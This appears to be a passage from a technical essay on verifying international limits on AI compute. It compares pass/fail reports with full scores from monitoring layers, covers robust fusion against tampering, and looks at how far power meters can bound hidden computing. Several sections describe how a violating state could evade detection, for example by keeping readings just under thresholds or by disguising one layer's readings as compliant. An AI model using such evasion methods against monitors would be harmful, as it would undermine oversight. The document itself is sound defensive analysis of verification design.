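The factor arises when strong but rare readings carry as much information in total as weak but common ones. In a simplified version of the distribution used in the proof, readings come in 20 grades. Grade 1 occurs about once in a million readings and has a likelihood ratio of either 1.71 or 0.29. Each later grade is twice as common as the one before, and its ratios are √2 times closer to 1. Grade 20 makes up half of all readings and has ratios of 1.001 and 0.999. In every grade, half of a compliant prover's readings point towards violation and half point away from it.

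The information in a reading grows roughly with the square of its likelihood ratio's distance from 1. If that square halves from each of 20 grades to the next while the number of readings doubles, all the grades contribute about equally. A verifier who sees the grades can weight each one properly. But a threshold at 1 counts a rare strong reading the same as a common weak one, and a higher threshold isolates the strong readings but discards the information in the weak ones. The best single pass/fail bit keeps roughly 29% of the information, so the verifier needs about three and a half times as many readings. With 40 grades, the bit keeps about 14% and the verifier needs about seven times as many.

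These are extreme cases. For error rates of 5% each, even a verifier who saw the full readings would need over a million of them with 20 grades and about 600 billion with 40. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the penalty is modest unless each reading carries almost no information. The theorem does not give usable numbers for a small set of readings, since one of the inequalities behind it contains a constant of 1,800. For limited samples, *On the Performance Degradation from One-Bit Quantized Detection* (Willett and Swaszek, 1995) uses the performance of a one-bit system to derive upper limits on the detection rate that full data could achieve at the same false-alarm rate. A verifier who knew only a pass/fail system's error rates could use such limits to judge how much better they might do with the hidden scores.

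The logarithmic bound also assumes that the bit is chosen well. Pensia and colleagues show that failing every reading that is more probable under violation than under compliance can be a very bad rule. In a case modelled on theirs, a compliant prover produces two kinds of reading, A and B, half the time each. A violator produces A 48% of the time, B 51% of the time, and 1% of the time a third reading, C, that never occurs under compliance. The rule fails both B and C, so violators fail 52% of the time and compliant provers 50%. The verifier then needs about 6,800 reports to bring both error rates down to 5%. A rule that fails only C needs about 300 reports to catch 95% of violators, and it never fails a compliant prover.

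But a violator who learned about that rule would try to suppress the telltale reading. If the violator managed to replace it with A, every report would be a pass, and the rule would catch nobody. The obvious rule would still work, but it would now need about 27,000 reports. Pensia and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best bit for an accurate description of violators fails after a very small change in their behaviour. They also show that if the verifier can put a small enough limit on how far a violator could shift the probabilities, it can choose a bit that allows for the shift. That bit again needs more reports than the best robust test on full readings, by at most a logarithmic factor. In AI verification the hard part would be finding the limit, since the violator may be a state with years to prepare.

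A single bit is much less adequate when the verifier wants to know what a prover is doing, not just whether it is complying. If there are *M* possible explanations for the readings, the number of full readings needed to identify the right one grows at most with the logarithm of *M*. With one bit per reading, Pensia and colleagues prove that the number can grow in proportion to *M* itself, even if the rule for choosing each bit can depend on earlier reports. A power sensor that reports only pass or fail might work well as an alarm but poorly for identifying which of a hundred workloads set it off.

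The original bound for two alternatives covered only a verifier who considered violation and compliance equally likely. A later extension left open whether the penalty grew when violations were rare, as they should be under an agreement. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) shows that the logarithmic bound still holds in that case and is tight up to a constant. The theorem applies only when each reading is fairly weak, which under the bell-curve assumptions means a separation below about 1.5. The running example is slightly above that limit, so the theorem does not cover it.

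Their paper also considers whether the layers could do better by reporting in turn, so that each could adjust its threshold after seeing the earlier reports, for example by raising it after a run of failures. Kazemi and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of readings by at most a factor of four compared with using the same rule every time. They describe this as no significant help, because mathematicians in this field ignore constant factors, but a fourfold reduction could matter to a verifier. In the running example, though, the long-run saving can't exceed a factor of 1.6, which is the difference between using bits and using full scores, because no scheme of reports can do better than the scores themselves.

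It remains unknown how much the layers could benefit if each could send several messages about the same reading. Zhu and Chen's results suggest that they could benefit a lot in some settings. In their network, sensors exchange one bit at a time with their neighbours over many rounds until they agree on an estimate of the average evidence. A large enough network achieves the same error exponent as a single analyst with all the data. But each round discloses another bit about the same score, so a prover who agreed to one bit per message could end up revealing far more than one bit per reading.

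### Many coarse reports or a few detailed ones

If the prover limits the total number of bits it will disclose, the verifier must choose between many one-bit reports and fewer detailed ones. Engineers faced the same choice with wireless sensors, which share a limited radio channel. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003), in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, studied sensors looking for a known signal in normally distributed noise. They found that adding sensors helped more than getting more detail from each one. Identical one-bit sensors were asymptotically optimal, meaning that no other arrangement did better in the limit of many observations.

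A later overview, *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), shows that one-bit sensors outperform fewer, more detailed sensors using the same total number of bits if the best single bit keeps more than half the Chernoff information of the full reading. A more detailed sensor needs at least two bits and can't convey more information than its full reading contains. Two one-bit sensors use the same two bits and together convey more information than one full reading.

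Normal scores pass this test at every separation, since the fraction falls towards one half but never reaches it. Suppose the prover in the running example will disclose ten bits. Ten one-bit reports have a combined exponent of 3.1, while five two-bit reports could not exceed 2.5, even if two bits conveyed the full score. The overview recommends that designers compare relative entropies instead if the false-alarm rate is fixed. A threshold of 2.33 would then keep a fraction of only 0.21, which is much too little to justify many coarse reports.

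Identical layers can also all use the same rule when there are many of them and only two hypotheses, as Tsitsiklis (1987) proved for sensors in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*. With only a few identical sensors, different thresholds are sometimes better. A stack of five layers is small enough for this exception to matter.

These results depend on the assumptions that radio capacity is the scarce resource and that more sensors are available. An AI verifier may be limited more by the number of readings it can get than by the number of bits available to report them.

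### Can the verifier get more readings?

Some layers produce plenty of readings. A power monitor with five-second windows produces 17,280 a day, so needing 1.6 times as many might delay a verdict by minutes. An auditor who repeats random pieces of declared work can also choose more pieces, though this takes more computing.

Other layers can't collect readings faster. If a verifier interviewed staff once a quarter, and each round were as informative as one reading in the running example, six rounds of full scores would take a year and a half, and nine rounds of pass/fail reports would take more than two years. A prohibited training run could be over by then. An interviewer can also question only a limited number of people, and colleagues who have heard the same cover story don't provide independent evidence.

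The independence assumption is also a problem for the automatic layers. In their overview, Chamberland and Veeravalli consider it reasonable when the noise comes from the limited accuracy of each sensor, but it may fail if the noise comes from outside the sensors or the observed process is itself random. In a data centre, an ageing power supply or an unusual but permitted program could raise the scores of thousands of consecutive windows. Suppose half the variance in the scores comes from a permanent condition of this kind. Then an unlimited number of windows would provide no more evidence than two independent ones. With a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier would catch at most 69% of violators, whether the layer reported full scores or only pass or fail.

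The prover's countermeasures may matter more than the threshold. The exponent for full scores grows with the square of the separation, so a disguise that halves the separation from 2 to 1 quadruples the number of readings the verifier needs. Reducing each score to one bit multiplies that number by only about 1.6.

The verifier can't make up for the information a threshold discards by adding more kinds of layer. Baker and colleagues describe only six, and some may yield only one usable result before the verifier has to reach a verdict. With five middling layers and one reading from each, the verifier has no extra readings to compensate for the lost information, so it misses more violations.

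## Five layers combined by votes and by likelihoods

In the running example, a verifier who sees all five scores and adds them up misses 1.6% of violations. A verifier who sees only five pass/fail reports and counts the failures misses 8.0%, about five times as many, even with the best choice of thresholds. Both verifiers flag 1% of compliant provers.

### Adding the scores

The best way to combine the scores follows from the likelihood ratio. Because the layers are independent, the verifier can multiply their ratios. Each layer's ratio is *e*<sup>2*x* − 2</sup>, so the ratio for all five is

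$$\Lambda = e^{2x_1-2} \times \dots \times e^{2x_5-2} = e^{2S-10}$$

where *S* is the sum of the scores. The ratio depends on nothing except the sum, and it rises as the sum rises. By Neyman and Pearson's result, the best rule is therefore to flag provers whose sum is too high.

The rest is arithmetic with the bell curve:

1. If the prover complies, the sum has a mean of 0. The variances of independent scores add up, so its variance is 5 and its standard deviation is √5, or 2.236.
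2. A normal variable is more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time. The verifier should therefore raise the alarm when the sum exceeds 2.326 × 2.236 = 5.20.
3. If the prover violates the agreement, the sum has a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation. The alarm level is then 4.80 below the mean, or 2.146 standard deviations.
4. A normal variable falls that far below its mean 1.6% of the time, and this is the miss rate.

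Five mediocre layers together work like one good layer with a separation of 10 / 2.236 = 4.47 instead of 2.

### Counting the failures

With pass/fail reports, the verifier has to decide how many failures justify an alarm. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least *k* failures is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls this the *k*-out-of-*n* rule. The formula gives the combined false-alarm rate if *p* is each layer's false-alarm rate, and the combined detection rate if *p* is each layer's detection rate.

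Suppose the verifier flags a prover that fails at least three of the five layers. The combined false-alarm rate is 1% when each layer's own rate is 10.6%. A compliant prover then fails exactly three layers 0.94% of the time and four or five layers 0.06% of the time. As before, this puts each layer's threshold at 1.25, where it catches 77.3% of violations. A violator fails exactly three layers 23.8% of the time, four layers 40.5% and all five 27.7%, so the combined detection rate is 92.0% and the miss rate is 8.0%.

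The same steps give the results for the other votes. In every row of the table, the combined false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Alarm if | Threshold at each layer | False-alarm rate of one layer | Detection rate of one layer | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one layer fails | 2.88 | 0.2% | 19% | 35% |
| two of five fail | 1.84 | 3.3% | 56% | 12% |
| three of five fail | 1.25 | 10.6% | 77% | 8.0% |
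| four of five fail | 0.77 | 22% | 89% | 9.4% |
| all five fail | 0.26 | 40% | 96% | 19% |
| the sum of scores exceeds 5.20 | none | – | – | 1.6% |

If one failure is enough for an alarm, each layer must require such strong evidence to report a failure that it rarely catches anything. If all five layers must fail, each can report a failure on much weaker evidence, but a single mistaken pass clears the violator. A majority vote lies between these extremes. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* found the same pattern in an experiment in which people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse when the rule required a larger one.

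Majority voting is the best rule here only because the layers' thresholds can be adjusted to suit it. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that when there are two kinds of error, majority voting is often worse than requiring some other number of votes. Suppose five teams each built a layer to work alone, with a threshold of 2.33 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A majority vote of these layers would almost never flag a compliant prover, but it would miss 73% of violations. Requiring only two failures would reduce the misses to 39%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Requiring only one would reduce them to 10%, but would exceed the 1% limit on false alarms.

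Votes are also hard to fine-tune. With thresholds at 1.25, requiring two failures instead of three raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%, and no vote count gives a rate in between. A verifier with full scores can choose any rate by adjusting the alarm level.

The best way for the verifier to combine the five bits is the Chair–Varshney rule, which adds the logarithms of the reports' likelihood ratios. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of methods for combining sensor reports, that this rule is optimal only for the information that the bits retain. When the layers are independent and have the same error rates, the rule reduces to counting failures. The verifier in the running example already uses the bits as well as possible, so the remaining loss comes from the thresholds.

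With seven pass/fail layers, the best vote misses 2.1% of violations, and with eight it misses 1.1%, so the verifier needs eight pass/fail layers to match five that report full scores. That is 1.6 times as many, about the same ratio as for a long series of readings from one layer, but adding layers is much harder than taking more readings.

### Near misses

Suppose every layer gives a score of 1.2. Each score is below the threshold of 1.25, so the verifier receives five passes. But the scores sum to 6.0, well above the alarm level of 5.20, and fewer than 0.4% of compliant provers would have a sum that high.

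The two verifiers would revise their estimates in opposite directions. A score of 1.2 has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but five of them multiply to 7.4. A pass has a ratio of 0.25, and five multiply to 0.001. If both verifiers initially thought that one prover in a hundred cheats, the verifier with the scores would now put the probability of a violation at about 7%, and the verifier with the passes would put it at about one in 95,000.

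A violator passes all five layers only 0.06% of the time. The vote misses 8.0% of violators, and 7.0 of those percentage points come from violators with two failures and three passes. This pattern has a likelihood ratio of 0.87, so it is almost no evidence either way. The underlying scores are usually much more informative, because violators tend to fail by a wide margin and pass narrowly. Among provers with two failures, violators have an average sum of 6.8 and compliant provers 2.8. A verifier who added the scores would catch at least four fifths of the violators who get past the vote.

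Majority voting also leads to accusations against some provers who would be cleared if the scores were summed. If three layers give 1.3 and the other two give −0.5, the majority vote raises the alarm. But the sum is only 2.9, and these scores are about 67 times more probable under compliance than under violation. A compliant prover with these scores would face an investigation because three of them were slightly above the threshold.

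Near misses could be more common with a real violator than in the example, which assumes that violators can't influence their scores. A state that knew the thresholds would have a reason to keep its activity just quiet enough to pass each layer. It could do this more easily if the verifier never learned how close the scores were.

### Evidence in every layer or in only one

In the running example, a violation raises every score by 2. A different violation might leave four layers unaffected and show up very clearly in the fifth. For instance, a whistleblower might reveal a project hidden from every sensor.

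To make the two cases comparable, suppose the fifth layer's mean score rises by 4.47. If the verifier knew to watch that layer, a threshold of 2.33 on it alone would miss 1.6% of violations, the same share the sum misses when the evidence is spread evenly. But the verifier doesn't know in advance which layer's score will rise.

The any-one rule, which was the worst vote in the table, now misses only 5.5% of violations, about the same as the best possible rule using full scores. The full-score rule averages the likelihood ratios for the five layers in which the violation might appear, and the highest score almost completely determines that average. Knowing the other four scores exactly therefore barely helps, so the pass/fail reports lose almost nothing.

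Simple addition misses 63% of violations in this case because the four unaffected layers add noise but no evidence. The majority vote misses 94%, because it can catch the violator only if two of the unaffected layers also happen to fail.

Weak evidence in every layer has the opposite effect. If a violation raises each score by only 1, the sum catches 46% of violations, the three-of-five rule catches 32%, and the any-one rule catches 14%. Pass/fail reports therefore lose a lot of detection power when the evidence is spread thinly across layers, but little when one layer is likely to detect the violation on its own.

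Full scores also help because a verifier usually can't predict which kind of violation will occur. The verifier can use them to run two tests at once, flagging a prover if the sum of the scores exceeds 5.76 or if any single score exceeds 3.09. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so together they flag at most 1% of compliant provers. They miss at most 2.9% of violations spread across all five layers and at most 8.3% of violations concentrated in one.

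A layer that reports one bit must use a single threshold. A threshold of 1.25 suits the majority vote, which misses nearly all concentrated violations, while 2.88 suits the any-one rule, which misses 35% of spread violations.

### When a layer breaks or someone tampers with it

The comparison so far has assumed that every layer works properly. The best argument for combining layers by votes is that one faulty layer does less harm than it would if they were combined by likelihoods.

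Suppose the prover is compliant, but one sensor has aged and its scores have drifted upwards by 4. The sum then has a mean of 4 instead of 0 and exceeds 5.20 about 30% of the time. Under the majority vote, the faulty layer reports a fail almost every time, but the verifier still needs two more fails from the four working layers to accuse the prover, which happens 5.8% of the time. If the scores drifted by 10, a verifier using the sum would accuse 98% of compliant provers, while the vote's false-alarm rate would stay at 5.8%.

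Suppose the prover is violating the agreement and can lower one layer's score by 4. The sum's mean falls from 10 to 6, and its detection rate falls from 98% to 64%. The vote loses only that layer, so it needs three failures from the other four, and its detection rate falls from 92% to 78%. If the prover could lower the score by 10, the vote would still catch 78% of violators, but the sum would catch only 1%, which is no better than accusing provers at random.

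The vote holds up better because one bit limits how much any layer can influence the verdict. A failure can multiply the likelihood ratio by only 7.3, and a pass can divide it by only 4. But a full score of 4 multiplies it by about 400, and a score of −4 divides it by about 22,000, so one extreme score can outweigh everything the other four layers detected.

Engineers have seen this trade-off in networks of physical sensors. In *Fault tolerance in collaborative sensor networks for target detection*, Clouqueur, Saluja and Ramanathan (2004) compared pooling the sensors' measurements with pooling their decisions. They found that pooling decisions becomes better as the proportion of faulty sensors grows.

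The vote protects the prover much better against one bad layer than against small errors in all five. If the scores from all five layers drift upwards by 0.5, perhaps because the equipment was calibrated on an older type of work, the false-alarm rate rises to 11% under the sum and 8% under the vote. If the scores of compliant provers vary more than the designers thought, with a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the rate rises to 2.6% under both.

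Voting also works poorly when a layer stops reporting. Abdelkader and colleagues note that the verifier must then adjust the required number of votes and the threshold. If the verifier still requires three failures with only four layers reporting, it misses 22% of violations. Lowering the four thresholds to 1.08 would reduce this to 15%, but someone would have to change the settings inside the prover's sealed equipment. If the layers report full scores, the verifier only has to lower its own alarm level to 4.65, and it misses 4.7% of violations.

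### Capping the scores

The verifier can limit each layer's influence without reducing its score to one bit by capping the scores before adding them. In the running example, suppose that any score above 2, the mean under violation, counts as 2, and any score below 0, the mean under compliance, counts as 0. One layer can then multiply or divide the likelihood ratio by at most 7.4, so its influence is similar to that of a vote. Scores between the limits are added unchanged.

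The alarm level has to rise slightly, from 5.20 to 5.31, to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. The results are as follows:

- When every layer works, the capped sum misses about 2.6% of violations, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary sum and 8.0% for the vote.
- When one honest layer drifts upwards by 4, it flags about 7.5% of compliant provers, compared with 30% and 5.8%.
- When a violator lowers one score by 4, it catches about 84% of violations, compared with 64% and 78%.

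The capped sum keeps most of the advantage of full scores and most of the robustness of votes. It does slightly worse than the vote when a layer drifts, but better when every layer works or when a violator tampers with one. Votes therefore help mainly by limiting each layer's influence. A cap also does this and discards only the detail at the two ends of the scale, so a single bit loses more information than necessary. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (Mao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes pass/fail reports as an extreme case of rounding a likelihood ratio before sending it.

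Peter Huber introduced this idea in 1965. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) reviews his result and later work. Huber assumed that some fraction of the observations could be corrupted in any way, and looked for the test with the best worst-case performance. He proved that this test clips each likelihood ratio at an upper and a lower limit, which depend on the size of the corrupted fraction, and then multiplies the ratios as usual. The caps of 0 and 2 in this example are convenient round numbers, so better ones may exist.

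The more protection the parties want against broken layers, the more violations they will miss. Suppose the agreement required a false-alarm rate of at most 1% even if one of the five layers was broken in the worst possible way. The ordinary sum could never meet this requirement, because a single broken layer could make it arbitrarily high. The best vote would require four failures, with each threshold at 1.08, and would miss 22% of violations when every layer worked. The capped sum would need an alarm level of about 6.6 and would miss about 13%. In response to the complaint that such tests waste performance, Fauß and colleagues compare them to a smoke detector, which has to work for years in a dusty basement and not just in a laboratory.

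Their review also casts doubt on the idea that tampering would produce extreme scores, because the most damaging false observations look like normal data from the opposite hypothesis. A violator who lowers a score by 4 gives that layer a mean of −2, which is lower than about 98% of compliant scores and might well make a verifier who saw the score suspicious. A more careful violator would lower the mean by only 2, so that the layer looked exactly as it would under compliance. The ordinary sum would then catch 89% of violations, the capped sum about 88%, and the vote 80%. The vote's insensitivity to extreme scores doesn't help against this kind of tampering.

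Fauß and colleagues describe a breakdown point, the level of corruption at which the worst-case distributions under the two hypotheses become identical and no test can do better than guessing. For a separation of 2, this happens when each score has a 41% chance of being corrupted, whether by faults that make compliant provers look suspicious or by tampering that makes violators look innocent. Capping and voting can protect a stack of five layers from one bad layer, but offer little protection if two or three are unreliable.

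A violator might also change tactics from month to month after seeing which ones worked. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes extensions of Huber's method that keep their error guarantee over a series of observations, even if the corruption at each step depends on what happened earlier.

### What the example assumes

These figures depend on three assumptions: the layers are equally good, the verifier knows how the scores are distributed, and the layers' errors are independent.

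Real layers won't be equally good. A power sensor may be far more reliable than an interview, and counting their failures equally would waste some of the sensor's evidence. Suppose four layers have the running example's false-alarm rate of 10.6% and detection rate of 77.3%, while the fifth has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%. Under the Chair–Varshney rule, a failure at the fifth layer has 2.3 times the weight of a failure at any other layer, and a pass has 3.3 times the weight of a pass at any other. A verifier who adds scores should also give more weight to the better layers. If the scores all have the same standard deviation, each layer's weight should be proportional to its separation.

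To use either kind of weight, the verifier must know how reliable each layer is. Kimpson measured this for his sensor, but no such figures exist for whistleblower programmes. An equal count is easier for the parties to agree on and may be sensible when they have no good estimates, but it doesn't make the best use of the reports.

The second assumption is less demanding than it seems. When the layers are equal and the scores are normal with the same spread under both hypotheses, adding the scores is the best rule no matter how far apart the two hypotheses' mean scores are. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know how much a violation will shift the scores, as long as it shifts them equally in every layer. To set the alarm level, the verifier only needs to know how compliant provers score, which the parties can measure during a trial period when both accept that the work is permitted.

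It is harder to make sure that a higher score is always more suspicious. This is true of the scores in the running example, but it may not be true of a raw measurement. For example, prohibited work might make a chip's power draw fluctuate more, so that unusually low readings were as suspicious as unusually high ones. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals*, studied sensors looking for a faint signal that changed the spread of the measurements but not their mean. When each sensor compared its raw measurement with a threshold and sent one bit, the network needed 3.3 times as many sensors as one that pooled the full measurements. When each sensor compared its likelihood ratio with a threshold instead, the network needed only 1.53 times as many. The second method took no more computing at the sensors, because here it only meant ignoring the measurement's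 sign. A poor choice of score was therefore responsible for more than half of the extra sensors, and designers could avoid that part of the loss without disclosing anything more.

Independence matters for both votes and sums, because three failures may be little more convincing than one if the same cause raises several scores.

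## Violations visible only when layers' data are joined

A shared cause can also help the verifier. If the same innocent cause moves two readings together, the verifier can cancel it out by subtracting one reading from the other. The difference may reveal a discrepancy that neither reading shows by itself. Finding it requires raw-data fusion, because a person or system has to see both readings at once. Soft fusion loses nothing when layers are independent, but it can't find a discrepancy between them.

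### A meter and a recomputation

Suppose a power meter records a cluster's daily energy use. Permitted workloads use an average of 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 10 because they vary a lot. The meter's error has a standard deviation of 1, and hidden work adds 5 units.

The meter alone catches few violations. Its readings have a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²), or 10.05, so the separation is only 0.5. To keep false alarms at 1%, the verifier can flag only readings above 123.4, which catches 3.37% of violations. Even a meter with no error would catch only 3.39%, because nearly all the variation comes from the workloads.

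A second layer re-runs the declared work on the verifier's own machines and estimates how much energy that work needs, also with an error of 1. The re-run doesn't include the hidden work, so its estimate has the same distribution whether or not the prover is cheating, and its likelihood ratio is always 1. A verifier who multiplies the two layers' ratios therefore gets the meter's ratio and still catches 3.4% of violations.

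If *M* is the meter reading and *R* is the recomputed energy, then

$$M - R = \text{hidden work} + \text{meter error} - \text{recomputation error}$$

Subtracting *R* removes the workload's energy. The difference has a mean of 0 under compliance and 5 under violation, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the means are 3.5 standard deviations apart. Flagging differences above 3.29 keeps false alarms at 1% and catches 88.7% of violations. The best possible rule, which subtracts 0.99 × *R* instead of *R*, catches 88.8%.

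On a day when the meter reads 97 and the recomputation gives 92, both values are a little below average, so both layers pass. The meter's likelihood ratio is 0.76, which is slight evidence of compliance. But only about one compliant prover in 5,000 would show a gap of 5 or more, and the likelihood ratio for the pair of readings is about 440. A verifier who initially thought that one prover in a hundred cheats would lower the probability of a violation to 0.8% using the separate ratios, but raise it to 82% using the pair.

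The pair's ratio splits into two factors:

$$\Lambda(M, R) = \Lambda(R) \times \Lambda(M \mid R)$$

The recomputation's own ratio, Λ(*R*), is 1, so all the evidence is in Λ(*M* | *R*), the ratio for the meter reading once the verifier knows how much energy the declared work needed. Neither layer can calculate this ratio from its own data, so even a precise report of a layer's own likelihood ratio would convey none of that evidence.

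The verifier can catch slightly more violations by reading the pass/fail reports together and treating a high meter reading paired with a low recomputation as suspicious. With one threshold at each layer, the best thresholds are about 103.4 for the meter and 102.6 for the recomputation, which catch about 17% of violations. This method works only when the declared work happens to need an amount of energy close to the thresholds.

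The verifier could also collect meter readings over many days. Hidden work raises the meter's average, so about 50 independent days of readings would be as informative as one day's comparison. But this assumes that the hidden work continues throughout and that the verifier knows exactly how much energy permitted work uses on average. If customers moved to heavier workloads, an honest prover would look the same as one who was cheating.

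The comparison has its own weakness, since it depends on the two instruments agreeing. If the verifier's machines used two units less energy than the prover's for the same work, the comparison would flag 18% of compliant provers, while a check using the meter alone would be unaffected.

Baker and colleagues use a comparison of this kind, which they call compute accounting, in their analog-sensor layer. They point out that chips in honest use achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. If the verifier assumes that the prover's software is efficient, an honest prover with slow software may be unable to account for all its chip time. They suggest that the verifier could help such provers improve their software.

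### When each layer looks normal

Engineers usually design layers one at a time, which is sound when the layers are independent. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) notes that a likelihood-ratio test at each sensor is optimal if the sensors' observations are independent under each hypothesis. The meter and the recomputation do not meet that condition because both measure the same workload.

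As an extreme example, suppose two sensors each record every minute whether a cluster's load is high or low, and each finds it high half the time. The sensors nearly always agree under compliance, but their readings are unrelated under violation. A monthly report on whether each sensor's proportion of high readings was normal would contain no evidence of the violation. Someone who compared each pair of readings would detect it within minutes, because unrelated sensors agree seven times in a row less than 1% of the time.

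Information theorists have a general result for two layers that each see a long series of readings but can send almost nothing, meaning that the number of bits per reading tends to zero. Watanabe (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson Test for Zero-Rate Multiterminal Hypothesis Testing*, gives the best possible exponent for the miss rate when false alarms also become negligible:

$$E = \min_{\tilde{P}} D(\tilde{P} \,\|\, V)$$

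*V* is the joint distribution of the two layers' readings under violation, and *D* is the relative entropy. The minimum is over every joint distribution P̃ in which each layer's own readings have the same distribution as under compliance. If a violation changes only the relationship between the layers, *V* is one of these distributions. Its relative entropy from itself is zero, so *E* is zero, and the miss rate can't fall exponentially however long the layers run. The layers could still send a few complete readings for comparison, but the remaining readings would add very little.

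A few extra bits about each layer's own evidence don't change this. *Collaborative Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows that when communication is this limited, one bit is enough to achieve the best error exponent, and further exchanges between the layers do not improve it. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Collaborative Detection* (2018) describes a suitable bit, a pass/fail report that indicates whether a layer's readings look typical of compliance. In the long run, this report works as well as any other very short message, though in some cases no such message works well.

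To join the data, the verifier must also know how the readings should vary together. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) points out that existing rules for combining correlated decisions need some of this information in advance, and that the best rule becomes much more complicated with more than two sensors. A meter and a recomputation are easy to join because, by physics, their energies should match. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a power trace should vary with what an engineer says in an interview.

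### How much computing a power meter can rule out

A real power meter faces a harder problem than the one in the example, because the verifier wants to know how many operations a chip performed and the meter measures only energy. If a chip used 100 joules, it might have performed 50 units of work at 2 joules each or 100 units at 1 joule each. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power *P* as

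$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the overhead for things like cooling and idle circuits. The meter shows *P* but none of the quantities on the right.

The resulting uncertainty can be summarised as β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the power record cannot rule out, divided by the most computing the machine could do in the same period. If β is 0.5, the record cannot rule out hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity. β can exceed 1 because capacity is calculated for the number format that the prover declared, and chips process some other formats faster.

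Two limits determine β, one from energy and one from time. The total energy must remain plausible for the declared work, and the hidden work must fit in the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity, then

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\; h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma \;\right]$$

The numerator is the verifier's uncertainty about how much energy a declared operation uses, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use. *b* covers uncertainty about overhead, and γ is the speed of the fastest undeclared format relative to the declared one. More declared work loosens the energy limit on hidden work but leaves less time for it.

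Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI data centres:

- They ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a standard 16-bit format, the range shrinks to between 1.10 and 2.19.
- They recorded the chip's power with no declared work running. It varied from 63 to 96 watts depending on what the chip had been doing, and an allowance for meter error widened the range to 41 watts.
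- They added known amounts of extra computing to a ten-second window and measured how much the energy rose. They put the lowest cost of an extra operation at 0.51 picojoules.

In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity. The energy limit on hidden work is then 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51 + 0.26, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2. Both come to 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

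This is an upper bound and may be too pessimistic, since it combines the worst value of each quantity and perhaps no real workload reaches them all at once. To find how much of the range was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that used about the same energy but included undeclared work. The energy test accepted runs in which hidden work took up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for a meter that also confirms the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

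The calculation sets measurement noise to zero, so none of this comes from noise. Noise averages out over time, but averaging can't distinguish two workloads that use the same energy. Sampling the power more often wouldn't help either if the energy per operation can vary freely within its range, because a detailed power trace then gives no more information about the total computing than the total energy does. Kimpson and colleagues add that real chips can't change their power arbitrarily, so a verifier who modelled those constraints could probably narrow the range somewhat.

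Detailed traces are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of whole data centres and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, needing only two meter readings a second. Kimpson's single-chip monitor also tests what kind of work ran, not how much. A power meter could therefore be more useful for checking a ban on training in a given building than for checking a cap on total computing.

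To determine the total from the meter reading, the verifier needs other information. The table gives the worst-case β as the verifier adds information and assumptions. Each row includes those from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-executing it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
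| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI workloads measured in the study | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip with work already loaded | 0.059 |

Re-execution serves the same purpose here as in the meter example, but it needs a third reading, the chip's clock speed. A chip's voltage and energy per operation both rise with its clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know the prover's clock speed, the energy measured in the re-run may not apply, and β stays at about 1. No clock speed is forbidden, so the verifier needs this reading only to compare the other two. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing it is ready to use, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

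The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's and prover's hardware differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. The study found differences of 2% to 3% between A100s but did not test other GPU models. A gap of 0.2 picojoules would raise β to about 0.54. The last two rows depend on restrictions that the meter cannot check. The verifier could therefore achieve 0.059 if several favourable assumptions held. The clock reading is not available yet.

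Even 0.059 might leave a lot of computation undetected. The study measured only one model of chip, used the chip's built-in energy counter instead of an external meter, and offers no formula for a whole data centre. But if the same fraction applied to 100,000 chips, the undetected capacity would equal 5,900 chips, enough for the kind of large-scale work that Baker and colleagues' layers are meant to detect.

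### Limits split across several reports

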